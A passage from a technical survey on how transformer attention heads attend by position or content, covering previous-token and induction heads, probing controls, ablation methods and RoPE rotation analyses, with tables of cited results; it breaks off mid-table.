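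The experiment also can't identify previous-token heads. It measures attention from the last token of the prompt, which ends with the start of an answer ("Alice likes the color"), so the nearest tokens are all outside the list of 256 sentences. A previous-token head would give almost all of its attention to those nearby tokens, and its scores would depend on the small remainder that reaches the list. Because cosine similarity ignores size, that remainder counts as much as the attention of a head that attends mainly to the list. Swapping the tokens just before the query could fix this.

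*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, uses a simpler method that does target these heads. It runs the model on random tokens and averages each head's attention at offset −1. Neighbouring random tokens are unrelated, so a head that attends to related words should not favour the previous token. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 scored highest. This agrees with the low variability Vig and Belinkov measured for head 4.11, and together the results make a strong case that this head attends by position.

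### Scores for each rotation rate

In a RoPE model, one can also score each rotating pair separately, as if it were a small head. Gemma-2-2b-it has 128 pairs per head. Urrutia and colleagues found that the slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally, which fits the earlier construction of a previous-token head. Head 0 in layer 12 scored fairly high on both measures. Most of the length of its key vectors was in slow pairs and some was spread over intermediate ones, which would explain the mixed scores.

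The fastest pairs had high scores of both kinds in some heads. According to the theorem, this suggests nearly uniform attention, and the plots show the same. But averaging may have produced some of this uniformity. Each sentence in the list is about six tokens long, and the fastest pair completes a turn in 6.28 tokens. An average over a full turn is the same wherever the turn starts, so a pair could distinguish sharply between neighbouring tokens and still look uniform from one sentence to the next. This matters because the previous-token head that Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma 7B relies on fast pairs.

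### Tasks that need one kind of attention

Urrutia and colleagues also designed two tasks for models with one layer and one head. In the index task, the model sees a list of symbols followed by a number, and has to return the symbol at that position. They prove that a head acting symbolically can't solve it. In the retrieval task, the list contains pairs of a symbol and a number, and the model has to find the pair that matches a given symbol. A head acting positionally can't solve this task if it does no further processing after attention.

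One experiment used models with a single rotating pair, trained on sequences of 33 tokens at ten rotation rates, from no rotation to one full turn per sequence. Models with slow rotation did badly on the index task, and models with fast rotation did badly on retrieval. When the rotation was too slow for the index task, errors were most common for answers in the middle of the list. Slow rotation gives neighbouring positions similar scores, so a model can confuse a middle position with those on either side.

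A third task combines the two demands: the queried symbol occurs at least twice, and the model has to return the pair with its last occurrence. No model with a single rate could do this. A model with two pairs could, if one didn't rotate and the other rotated slowly. In the solution that Urrutia and colleagues construct, the score is

$$\text{match}(x_i, x_j) + \cos\big(\theta\,(i-j)\big)$$

The first term picks out copies of the symbol. The second falls slowly with distance and determines which copy gets the most attention. Together they form a content score plus a distance bias, as in a model with a learned table, but here they are built from rotations.

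These experiments are good evidence that a head needs suitable rotation rates, since only the rate changed between models. But a one-head model has no other rate to use if its single rate is unsuitable. Large models have many heads and many rates, and Barbero and colleagues removed the fastest quarter of the pairs from a 2-billion-parameter model with almost no loss.

The index task also shows that positional attention is broader than a distance preference. In the trained models, all keys point in roughly the same direction, while the query for each number points at a different angle. The query's content determines which position the head attends to, regardless of which tokens are listed. A T5-style bias can't do this on its own because it is the same for every query. Showing that a head has a fixed distance preference therefore requires varying the query too.

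In a follow-up, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) tracked the scores during training. They used a 12-layer model with one head per layer and two tasks that require up to four jumps back through a 17-token sequence. Numbers give the length of each jump in one task, and matching letters give the destination in the other. Both scores started high in every head because an untrained head attends almost evenly. By the time accuracy peaked, the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. On the number task, positional heads appeared one after another as the model learned to make one, two, three and then four jumps. The letter task needed only symbolic heads, and the model learned to make one to four jumps at about the same time.

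The letter model kept an accuracy above 90% on sequences of up to 850 tokens, while the number model barely worked beyond its training length. Urrutia and colleagues explain the difference by a limit on positional heads. If a head uses one rotating pair with arrows of length 1, the gap between its two highest scores on *n* tokens is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$, which is 0.068 for 17 tokens and 0.002 for 100. The gap shrinks because somewhere in a long sequence the pair comes almost exactly back into line. Additional pairs ease this limit, as they did in the construction of a previous-token head. GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 show a similar difference when they answer without reasoning. On sequences of length 32, each scored below 50% on a one-jump number task and above 88% on the letter version. But because these models are closed, we can't tell from their answers whether positional heads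 were responsible.

### Probing what a head writes

Permutation tests concern the QK circuit. Probing a previous-token head's output can show whether the head also passes on the identity of the previous token. One runs the model on a large amount of text, records the head's output at every token, and trains a linear classifier to predict the token at offset −1 from that output. One then measures the classifier's accuracy on text it hasn't seen.

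A probe can be highly accurate on a first-layer head's output even if the head's OV circuit is random. If the head gives 95% of its attention to the previous token, its output is nearly that token's value vector. A linear classifier can tell any set of distinct vectors apart, because finding the nearest one is a linear rule. The most useful comparison is therefore with a head that has the same attention pattern and a random OV circuit. If the trained circuit does no better, the probe's accuracy is evidence only of where the head attends.

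Several other controls are necessary:

- **Other offsets.** A probe that detects "York" can guess that the previous token was "New" even if the head never attended to it. The same probe trained for offsets −2, 0 and +1 shows how much comes from such guesses, and a probe on the current token's embedding gives a direct baseline.
- **Random labels.** A control task replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones, to see how much the probe can learn by memorizing. This doesn't work for token identity, since renaming the tokens leaves the problem exactly as hard. It does work for broader properties. If a probe can tell whether the previous token was a noun, it should do so better than it can separate two random halves of the vocabulary.
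- **Untrained models.** *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a probe can read token positions from a transformer with random weights and random inputs, and that it does better in models with more layers. Training clearly isn't the only source of decodable position.
- **Other places.** *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) looks for the first difference in a number sequence at token 27, and trains a control probe at token 57 to check whether the information is available everywhere.

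One can also remove the positional information and check whether the probe fails. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits an image model's activations into position and content parts, then probes for which of 256 places in the image a vector came from. It considers the split clean if the probe's accuracy on the content part is at chance, about 0.4%.

*Interpretability in the Wild* measures how strongly a head promotes a given token without training a probe, by taking the dot product of the head's output with the vector that the model uses to predict that token. This suits induction heads, whose output should raise the probability of the token they copy. The output of a previous-token head in an early layer may instead be used by later heads, in a form unrelated to prediction, so a low value wouldn't be evidence against its being a previous-token head.

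A single head may also be too small a unit to probe. In the model studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), head 1 of layer 1 gives most of its attention to the previous token on average, but many other heads also attend to it substantially. One component of the query weights and one of the key weights seem to produce this pattern across several heads. A probe on any one of these heads would capture only part of what the layer writes about the previous token.

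### What published probes have found

Published probes of heads with a learned bias table are hard to find and may not exist. The closest results come from probes of the residual stream rather than of single heads.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to predict the tokens at offsets −3 to +1 for every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. On ordinary text, information about the current and previous tokens faded gradually through the layers. At the last token of a multi-token name or word, it disappeared early and abruptly. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon failed to identify either word. For single-token names, the probes still identified the previous token at rates near 100%.

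Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name. They checked whether the drop came from the probes seeing too few names in training, and found that it didn't. The information may still survive in a form that probes trained mainly on other tokens can't decode. Either way, a probe at a late layer could fail to detect the contribution of a previous-token head, even if the model needed it to recognize the name.

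*Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) uses probes to test whether the last token of a prompt encodes the requested item's position in the prompt. For items near the middle, transformers averaged 2.2 to 3.4 times the accuracy of state-space models, which process text through a recurrent state instead of attention.

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained small two-layer networks to predict each token's position, from 0 to 1,023. By the middle layers, these networks could predict position about as well for a model without positional encoding as for one with learned position vectors. The model without positional encoding also appeared to contain more positional information than a model with ALiBi. Every head in the ALiBi model has a built-in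 distance bias, so the accuracy of decoding absolute position from the residual stream is weak evidence about the heads' distance preferences.

### Decodable information may go unused

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes linear probes as tests of what information a model represents, whether or not the model uses it. For example, a head could write the previous token's identity in a direction that no later component reads. A probe would detect that information, but removing it would not change the model's output.

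Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, measured both decodability and use in the same 665-million-parameter models, which differed only in how their layers handled attention and position. The models read a list of 20 objects in boxes and had to identify which box held a particular object. The study tested whether linear probes at layer 15 could decode each box's place in the list, where chance is 5%, and the object paired with it.

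To measure what information the model uses, Enouen and Galhotra copied part of the residual stream from a second prompt. They arranged that prompt so that a model that looks up a place in the list would name a different box from a model that looks up the object.

| Model | Place decoded | Object decoded | Answers that followed place | Answers that followed object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, all layers see the whole text | 94.8% | 99.0% | 17.6% | 56.6% |
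| RoPE, every other layer sees only 128 tokens | 91.6% | 98.8% | 19.4% | 46.6% |
| As above, but RoPE only in the 128-token layers | 82.7% | 99.4% | 10.0% | 68.6% |

In the first model, place was almost perfectly decodable, but fewer than a fifth of the answers followed it. In the second, place was slightly harder to decode and the model used it slightly more. The third model's result supports Enouen and Galhotra's explanation that weaker positional information leads a model to rely on content. They also note that this task strongly favours looking up the object. Across 29 tasks, 65% of the classifiable answers from Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger RoPE model, followed place.

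Haviv and colleagues used a different test of whether their model without positional encoding uses positional information. They shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one and compared how well the model predicted it with and without the shuffling. Shuffling raised the average loss from about 4 to about 11. The model clearly depends on word order, but shuffling destroys phrases along with positions, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the absolute positions that the probe decoded. Testing that would require altering the positional information inside the model while leaving the words in order.

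## What heads that attend to one fixed offset do

A sharp peak at offset −1 shows that a head reads from the previous token, but not what the copied information is used for. To learn that, we have to trace which later components use it. The best understood use is in induction.

### The induction circuit

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output must make the model more likely to predict that token. On "A B … A", it attends from the second A to B and raises the probability that the model predicts B next. Because the tokens are random, the model can't guess B from its knowledge of language.

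The embedding of B contains no information about A, so the induction head can't find B without help from an earlier layer. The full circuit works as follows:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends to A and copies A's identity into the residual stream.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query that matches keys containing this copy of A.
3. The key at B contains the copy, so B gets a high attention score.
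4. The induction head copies B's identity to the position of the second A, where it raises the prediction of B.

Researchers call this K-composition, because the first head's output reaches the second head through its keys. Write *e*(*x*) for the embedding of token *x*, *O* for the OV circuit of the previous-token head, *w* for its attention weights and *M* for the QK product of the induction head. Leaving out position, normalization and all other components, the induction head's score is

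$$s_{ij} = e(x_i)^\top M\, e(x_j) + \sum_l w_{jl}\; e(x_i)^\top M\, O\, e(x_l)$$

If the previous-token head puts nearly all its weight on *l* = *j* − 1, the second term compares the current token with the token before *j*, as induction requires.

The second term is also proportional to *w*, so the induction head depends heavily on how sharp the earlier peak is. Suppose a perfect copy of A would give B a score 8 higher than every other token, and 500 tokens are visible:

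| Previous-token head's weight at offset −1 | B's score advantage | Induction head's attention to B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 | 86% |
| 83% | 6.6 | 61% |
| 17% | 1.4 | 0.8% |

The last two rows use the figures from the earlier example of a capped bias table, where a softmax over the entries gave the previous token 83% and the head actually gave it 17%. Attention of 83% would support a working induction head, but 17% would not unless training had also strengthened the copy.

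Olsson and colleagues tested how much depends on this copy by building the previous token into the keys. Each head in their modified models uses the key

$$k'_j = \sigma\, k_j + (1-\sigma)\, k_{j-1}$$

where σ is a learned number between 0 and 1. One-layer models normally can't form induction heads, because induction needs two heads in succession. They also show little in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues measure by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. With the modified keys, in-context learning did appear in one-layer models, and it appeared earlier in training in deeper ones. This is good evidence that access to the preceding token was what the one-layer models lacked. It doesn't follow that every previous-token head in a trained model exists to support induction.

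### Why induction heads can lack a distance preference

An induction head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token, wherever that copy is. If the current token is A and the token after its earlier copy is B, then B is at offset −9 when A last occurred 10 tokens ago, and at offset −299 when it was 300 tokens ago. The induction head, which is the second head in the circuit, therefore needs no distance preference, although the first head depends on an exact distance. This fits the nearly uniform kernels that Gibson found for three induction heads in GPT-2 small.

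Trained induction heads may still have a mild preference for recent tokens. Mistry and colleagues gave GPT-2 models a list of 500 common tokens in random order, followed by an exact repeat. They selected heads whose scores peaked at the token right after the earlier copy of the current token, comparing only positions within ten tokens of that copy. In GPT-2 small trained on Wikipedia articles, 20 heads qualified. The criterion is loose, since about 7 of the model's 144 heads would pass by chance if their peaks fell at random among the 21 positions.

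Away from the copy, the scores of the selected heads rose by about 0.003 per token towards the end of the list. If these scores enter the softmax directly, the rise over 500 tokens multiplies a token's weight by about 4. But the printed formula sums the scores over ten test sequences instead of averaging them. If the reported scores are sums, the factor would be only 1.2.

The scores also stayed high for a few tokens after the peak, falling by a factor of *e* about every three tokens, with no similar falloff before the peak. A slightly blurred previous-token head could produce this asymmetry. If it also attends to offset −2, it copies A into both B and the token after B, so the induction head matches that later token too, but more weakly. The causal mask prevents the previous-token head from copying A into any token before A.

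*induction heads illustrated* describes a version of the induction head that doesn't need a previous-token head. Instead, an earlier head finds the first A and copies its position to the second A. The induction head then uses this position in its query to attend one place further on. The post suggests that this version forms less easily because it requires arithmetic on positions. A model could therefore contain a working induction head that relies on a head attending to duplicates rather than to offset −1.

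Heads can also copy information other than a token's identity. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for viewing attention heads and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from Anthropic. One head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matches the "ee" sound in "gleam" with information, stored at the line break, that an "ee" sound came just before. The OV circuit then promotes a line break, just as a literal induction head would promote the token it attends to. The paper also reports heads that match words across languages and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Heads that copy literally tend to be in early layers, and looser versions appear in the middle layers.

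Composition can also make a head's attention look arbitrary. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a different head gave 87% of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. Luger and colleagues traced part of the cause to an earlier head that had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The attention fell to 8% when they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to a median of 27% with other African countries. This connection is not apparent from the words "Ivory" and "a" alone, and the earlier head attended based on content rather than a fixed offset.

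### How GPT-2 predicts acronyms

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, found previous-token heads in a different circuit, one that predicts acronyms. They gave GPT-2 small 800 prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", where the correct continuation is "WVZ". They chose words that split into two tokens, a capital letter and the rest. On average, the model scored the correct letter 2.22 higher than the highest-scoring wrong capital, which makes the correct letter about nine times as likely.

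To find the relevant heads, the researchers replaced activations with those from a prompt with some words or letters changed, and measured how much worse the prediction became. The circuit consists of eight of the model's 144 heads. Four of them, which the researchers call letter movers, attend from the partial acronym to the capital letter of the next word and copy that letter. With every head replaced by its average output, the score difference for the third letter was about −1. Restoring one letter mover, head 8.11, raised it to about 2. Restoring all eight heads brought performance to the full model's level or slightly above it.

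Heads 4.11, 1.0 and 2.2 play a smaller part. They move information about the preceding word to the capital of the next one, and their average attention shows the diagonal of a previous-token head. García-Carrasco and colleagues call them "fuzzy" previous-token heads. The fuzziness may be useful. In "Vibe Zipper", the token before "Z" is "ibe" and the capital "V" is at offset −2, so a head fixed on offset −1 would read only "ibe". A head that also attends to offset −2 could move the letter to "Z" directly. Offsets add across layers, so two heads that peak at −1 could also move it in two steps, with one copying "V" to "ibe" and the other, in a later layer, copying it to "Z".

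Replacing these heads' outputs did much less damage than replacing those of the letter movers. García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that the model can get the same information more easily from the letters it has already written. Head 4.11, which several methods identify as a previous-token head, makes a measurable but nearly redundant contribution here.

### Position from attention to the first token

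When the model predicts the first letter of the acronym, it has no earlier letters of the acronym to use, so it has to work out which capital comes first. García-Carrasco and colleagues expected the letter movers to use GPT-2's position vectors for this. But when they swapped the vectors of the first and third capitals, head 8.11's attention changed negligibly. Swapping the other pairs gave similar results, as did testing the other letter movers.

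They then tested the less direct signal described earlier, the share of attention that goes to the first token. This share tends to shrink as the text goes on. If a start marker precedes the example prompt, "W" is the third token and "Z" is the seventh, so a head that attends evenly would give the marker 33% of its attention from "W" and 14% from "Z".

For each head, the researchers swapped the attention weights that the first and third capitals give to the first token. They then made this swap simultaneously in all the heads where it had reduced performance by at least 1%. Head 8.11's attention shifted considerably, especially for the first letter. When they also swapped the position vectors, the average prediction for the first letter changed from the first word's capital to the third word's. Swaps between neighbouring words had little effect, probably because their weights are more similar.

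These experiments support the idea that GPT-2 gets word order partly from attention to the first token. But exchanging two weights without adjusting the others stops a head's weights from adding up to 1. In the example, the weights at "W" would add up to 81%. Some of the effect could come from this disturbance rather than from false information about position. A useful control would change the same weights by the same amount in a direction that doesn't suggest another word's position.

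If the explanation is right, a head can select a word by its place in a list without a peak at any offset. Part of the signal comes from attention to the first token, which studies of locality usually exclude as an attention sink.

### One head with several functions

A head's name often comes from the task that led researchers to it. Luger and colleagues looked again at a head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. They examined it on a broad range of texts and found three behaviours:

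| Behaviour | Example | Where the head attends |
|---|---|---|
| Years | "1776", split into "1" and "776" | From "776" to "1", at offset −1 |
| Long words | "interpretability", split into "interpret" and "ability" | From "ability" to "interpret", at offset −1 |
| Line breaks | The end of a line | To the previous line break, usually many tokens back |

Years and long words would both add to a peak at offset −1 in the head's attention profile, although they have little else in common. Line breaks would add a low bump further back, at a distance that depends on line length. Someone who saw only the profile might describe the head as a previous-token head with some noise.

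To check whether the model treats these as different cases, Luger and colleagues projected the head's queries, keys and outputs for strongly attended pairs onto their main directions of variation. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three projections. They regard such clusters as a way to generate hypotheses, since a difference between two groups of keys need not affect the attention score. They propose a stronger test, which they haven't done, of splitting the head into three, each with one behaviour, and checking that together they reproduce the original.

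Luger and colleagues also varied the year in a fixed prompt. The head attends strongly from the three-digit ending to "1" only for the years 1000 to 1986, even though the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way. They give no reason for the cutoff. The individual examples had suggested that the head does this for any three-digit ending. Neither the attention plots nor the breakdown of the scores had revealed the cutoff, probably because examples selected for strong attention don't include cases where attention is weak.

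The cutoff is evidence that this head does not attend by position alone. The "1" is in the same position in "1986" and "1987", so the difference in attention must come from the content. Testing different tokens at a fixed offset takes little compute, and one could do it for any head whose attention peaks at offset −1.

A single head can perform several functions because its output is a vector with many dimensions. The head can write information about years in one direction and information about word pieces in another, and different later components can read each. Luger and colleagues contrast this with a single neuron, which always writes in the same direction, so later components need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

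By contrast, another head, known from work on multiple-choice questions, had no such questions among its strongest examples, and its activations formed one continuous cloud. It seems to have a single, more general function, copying content that the model has marked as relevant, although Luger and colleagues aren't fully convinced of this.

### Joining word pieces

Heads commonly attend to the previous token to help merge the pieces of a long word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024), which studies how models assemble words from pieces, mentions earlier observations of heads that promote this merging. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what these heads contribute.

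One experiment artificially split English words that are normally single tokens in Llama 2 7B. For each word, it compared the model's internal state near the end of the network at the last piece with the state for the unsplit word. The state for "po" + "or" closely resembled the one for "poor" (cosine similarity 0.91), while the state for "err" + "or" was much further from the one for "error" (0.48). Both split words end in the piece "or", so any difference between their states there must come from what attention brings over from the first piece.

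Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at the last piece from a successful word into a failed one. In layer 1, the model's second layer, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and the successful word's state. No single component in any other layer had as large an effect. Three heads together closed 39% of the gap, more than the sum of their separate effects. The signal was almost entirely in the value vectors at the first piece, and replacing queries, keys or attention weights had almost no effect. A plot of attention by distance would therefore look much the same for both words, even though the heads copy different information.

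The MLP, the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer, then combines this information with the last piece. Busigin and Pinter showed this with pairs of words that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food". Swapping the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while swapping the MLP output in the same layer closed 53%. Kamoda and colleagues had pointed out that a model needs some way to avoid joining pieces when a word is already whole. The folder–food result suggests that the MLP could control this, while the heads copy the previous token in either case.

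Busigin and Pinter ran a similar exchange on ordinary two-word sequences to check whether the effect is specific to split words. This exchange closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Their example is "the cat" and "a cat", where the first word gives little information about the second. Pairs like "hot dog" and "wet dog" would be a harder control, because the first word changes the meaning of the second.

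The main experiments also can't establish that the three heads have a peak at offset −1. The input contained only a start marker and the two pieces, so a head that doesn't attend to the marker has little besides the previous token to attend to. Longer words give better evidence of short-range attention. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted the middle pieces of a word, the state at the last piece became less similar to the unsplit word, by up to 9% for words of three pieces and up to 21% for words of five. The middle pieces must be passing on information about the first piece, which would be unnecessary if every head could read it directly. All the words were split artificially, so it is uncertain whether rare words that the tokenizer always splits are processed the same way.

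Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models. Those with RoPE needed 1 to 5 layers to close 80% of the gap, and those with learned position vectors needed 5 to 10. They suggest that a head with direct access to relative position can attend sharply to the previous token early on, while the others must first compute relative position from absolute positions. They haven't tested this, but GPT-2 small is loosely consistent with it. Its local heads in the first layer spread their attention over about five tokens, and its best-known previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, are in later layers.

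### Telling the roles apart

Copying the previous token could also help a model recognize pairs of whole words. Kamoda and colleagues cite earlier work that found MLP neurons responding to compound words. They also found that head 0.7 of GPT-2 small, which matches "iens" with " sap", favours " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael" as partners for " Jackson". The head's QK circuit doesn't seem to distinguish pieces of a word from parts of a name.

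A head doesn't need a peak in its positional kernel to prefer familiar pairs either. Head 0.11 has a nearly uniform kernel, yet it scores 0.81 at picking out common pairs, second only to head 0.7. The local heads 0.3 and 0.4 score only 0.63 and 0.69.

What distinguishes the candidate roles is which component reads the copy, and when:

| Role of the head at offset −1 | Component that reads the copy | Observation that would support the role |
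|---|---|---|
| Feeding induction | The keys of a later head | On repeated random tokens, changing the copy only in those keys moves the later head's attention away from B |
| Joining word pieces | The MLP at the last piece | Changing the copy alters the result far more for split words than for pairs of whole words |
| Detecting word pairs | MLP neurons at the second word | Neurons that respond to "Michael Jackson", but to neither name in other pairs, stop responding when the copy changes |

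In each case, the experimenter has to change the copy only where the suspected component reads it. Replacing the head's whole output would disturb all three at once, so a drop in performance wouldn't identify the role.

The choice of text also matters, because a name that occurs twice can involve every role in the table. The model joins the name's pieces, recognizes the pair and predicts the repeat. Induction can only help from the second occurrence onward, so an effect at the first must come from something else. Replacing the text with random tokens removes most familiar words and pairs but leaves induction intact.

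One head may well pass more than one of these tests. If a head passes none of them, its copy may have a use that isn't in the table, or the copy may be redundant because other heads supply the same information.

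## Ablating heads and constraining them in training

Ablation means removing part of a model, or replacing it with something uninformative, and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. It can test whether a model depends on a head, which attention plots and probes cannot. But there are several ways to ablate a head, and a previous-token head may look essential under one method and unnecessary under another.

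### What each ablation removes

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero at every token, including any constant part that later layers have adapted to during training. Suppose a head writes 4 in some direction at half of the tokens and 6 at the other half. Zero ablation changes the residual stream by 4 or 6, although only the difference of 2 carries information about the text. Mean ablation writes the average, 5, at every token, which removes the same information but shifts the stream by only 1. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give this as the reason to prefer mean ablation, which is less likely to produce activations that never occur in normal use.

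Olsson and colleagues also describe a pattern-preserving ablation. They run the model normally and record every head's attention weights, then run it again without the ablated head while holding the other heads' attention weights at their recorded values. In an attention-only model, this amounts to subtracting from the output every term that contains the head, apart from the effect of the final normalization.

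This method can be badly misleading for a previous-token head, which supports induction by writing into the keys of a later head and so changing where that head attends. If the later head's attention weights stay fixed, the later head keeps attending to the right token, and the previous-token head seems to contribute almost nothing to induction.

The choice of measure also matters. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most heads other than induction heads *increased* in-context learning, measured as how much better the model predicts late tokens than early ones. They suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. If ablation damages the model's general knowledge, more of these predictions depend on the context, so the score rises even though the model has got worse.

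### Flattening only the learned bias

These three methods remove what the head copies, so none of them can isolate its distance preference. In a model with a learned bias table, setting all of a head's biases to the same value, while leaving its content score and OV circuit unchanged, is a more direct test. The head then attends based only on content. In the earlier example of "the cat sat", most of its attention would go to "the" instead of "cat".

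No published study seems to do this and measure the model's behaviour, although one could easily have escaped notice. The closest is *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, which measures the effect on attention. Its encoder has 36 heads, and each attention score is the sum of a content term, an absolute-position term and a T5-style bias. The study removed one term at a time before the softmax and measured how much the attention weights changed, averaged over 500 Wikipedia documents.

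No head depended mainly on the bias. Nine depended mainly on content, and absolute position strongly affected the rest. The bias supplemented content in those nine heads. In two heads of the last layer, which attend to similar tokens elsewhere in the text, the bias kept tokens from attending to themselves.

This is weak evidence about T5 itself. The encoder could also learn position in separate absolute-position vectors, so it needed the bias less than T5 does. The study also rescaled the three effects within each head, which shows their relative size but not whether any was large. And a big shift in attention needn't affect the output if the tokens involved have similar value vectors.

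The model that Chaabouni and colleagues trained on SCAN is a good candidate for the full test. One could flatten the biases of its 14 peaked heads and see whether accuracy on "jump twice" falls further than when one flattens the biases of 14 other heads. T5's layers share one table of biases, so one would have to change the biases as they enter a single layer.

A drop in accuracy would still need careful interpretation, because the content scores developed alongside the bias and may send attention somewhere harmful on their own, as they do to "the" in the example. Moving the peak from offset −1 to −2 would be a useful comparison, since it keeps the attention equally sharp. Another useful test would keep the head's bias and remove its content score. If the head really attends by distance, this should barely change the model's accuracy.

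In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes roughly the reverse test. In two-layer models without MLPs, he replaced the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to offset −1 and left its OV circuit intact. This recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating the head, so anything else its attention responds to has little effect on the loss. The same procedure worked less well for the induction head. An idealized pattern that attends to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and also matching on the two preceding tokens added another 10%.

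The five interventions compare as follows:

| Intervention | What it changes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The head's output becomes zero | Nothing the head writes |
| Mean ablation | The head's output becomes its average | The constant part of the output |
| Pattern-preserving ablation | The head's output becomes zero | Its influence on where later heads attend |
| Exact attention to offset −1 | The head ignores content when it attends | The OV circuit |
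| Flat bias | The bias favours no distance | The content score and the OV circuit |

### Removing direction from a RoPE head

RoPE has no bias to flatten, but one can remove part of the rotation's effect. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) does this for every head in three models. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026. This Li did not write the survey on position encoding cited earlier.

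The ablation relies on splitting the score of a rotating pair into two terms:

$$|q|\,|k|\big[\cos(\beta-\alpha)\cos((j-i)\theta) - \sin(\beta-\alpha)\sin((j-i)\theta)\big]$$

The first term has the same value at offsets −1 and +1, while the second changes sign, so only the second distinguishes "one back" from "one ahead". Li deletes the second term from all of a head's pairs.

The effect is easy to see in the one-pair previous-token head constructed earlier, which turns by 1 radian per token and has a key one radian ahead of its query:

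| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 5.4 | 10.0 | 5.4 | −4.2 |
| Score without the second term | 5.4 | 2.9 | −2.2 | −5.3 |

With distances 0 to 5 visible, the previous token's share drops from 98% to 8%, and the current token gets about 90%.

Li applied the ablation to one head at a time and measured the loss on an induction task. In each model, the largest effect came from one of the two heads with the highest previous-token scores:

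| Model | Head | Rank by previous-token score | Induction loss before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

This is good evidence that these three heads need the directional part of RoPE to support induction. The ablation does not change the OV circuit, so the damage must come from a change in where the heads attend. Li also plotted the score of head 5.2 against distance and found that the ablation flattened the peak at offset −1.

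In the abstract, Li describes the result as eliminating induction, which seems too strong. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so a loss of 2.24 means a typical probability of about 11%, down from 59%. If the task repeats random tokens, as Li's tests for identifying heads do, a Pythia model that couldn't use the earlier copy would have a loss of nearly 11.

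Ablating the other heads with a previous-token score above 0.5 had an effect close to zero, so a high score doesn't mean that a model relies on the head for induction. For between 92% and 99% of heads, ablation changed the loss by less than 0.01. A few heads with low scores had small effects, of at most 0.17.

Li attributes the null results to redundancy and, for the top-ranked head in Llama-3-8B, to its position in the first layer, too early to feed induction. First-layer heads can feed induction, though, as the previous-token heads in Scherlis's two-layer models did. These heads may also serve other purposes, such as joining word pieces, which an induction task wouldn't detect.

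The ablation isn't exactly equivalent to flattening a bias, because the term it deletes depends on the query and key as well as on distance, and the remaining term still varies with distance. In the Pythia models, RoPE rotates only a quarter of each query and key, so most of the QK circuit is unaffected.

### Signatures in the weights

Li's main finding concerns the QK product *M* before any rotation. If *M* is symmetric, swapping the query and key tokens leaves the score unchanged. *M* is always the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, whose contribution to the score changes sign when the tokens are swapped.

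To measure how rotational *M* is, Li uses its eigenvalues, the numbers that describe how a matrix stretches and turns space:

$$D = \frac{\sum_r |\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}$$

A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues and scores 0. A matrix that rotates a plane by an angle φ scores |sin φ|, so a quarter turn scores 1. Random matrices with the shape of a GPT-2 head score about 0.61, so a high score isn't in itself a sign of learning.

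For each of seven models, Li took the five heads with the highest previous-token scores and ranked their *D* against all heads in the same model. A percentile of 0.89 means that *D* is higher than in 89% of the heads.

| Model | How position enters | Median percentile of the five heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute positions | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute positions | 0.23 |
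| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute positions | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on a quarter of the dimensions | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of the dimensions | 0.85 |
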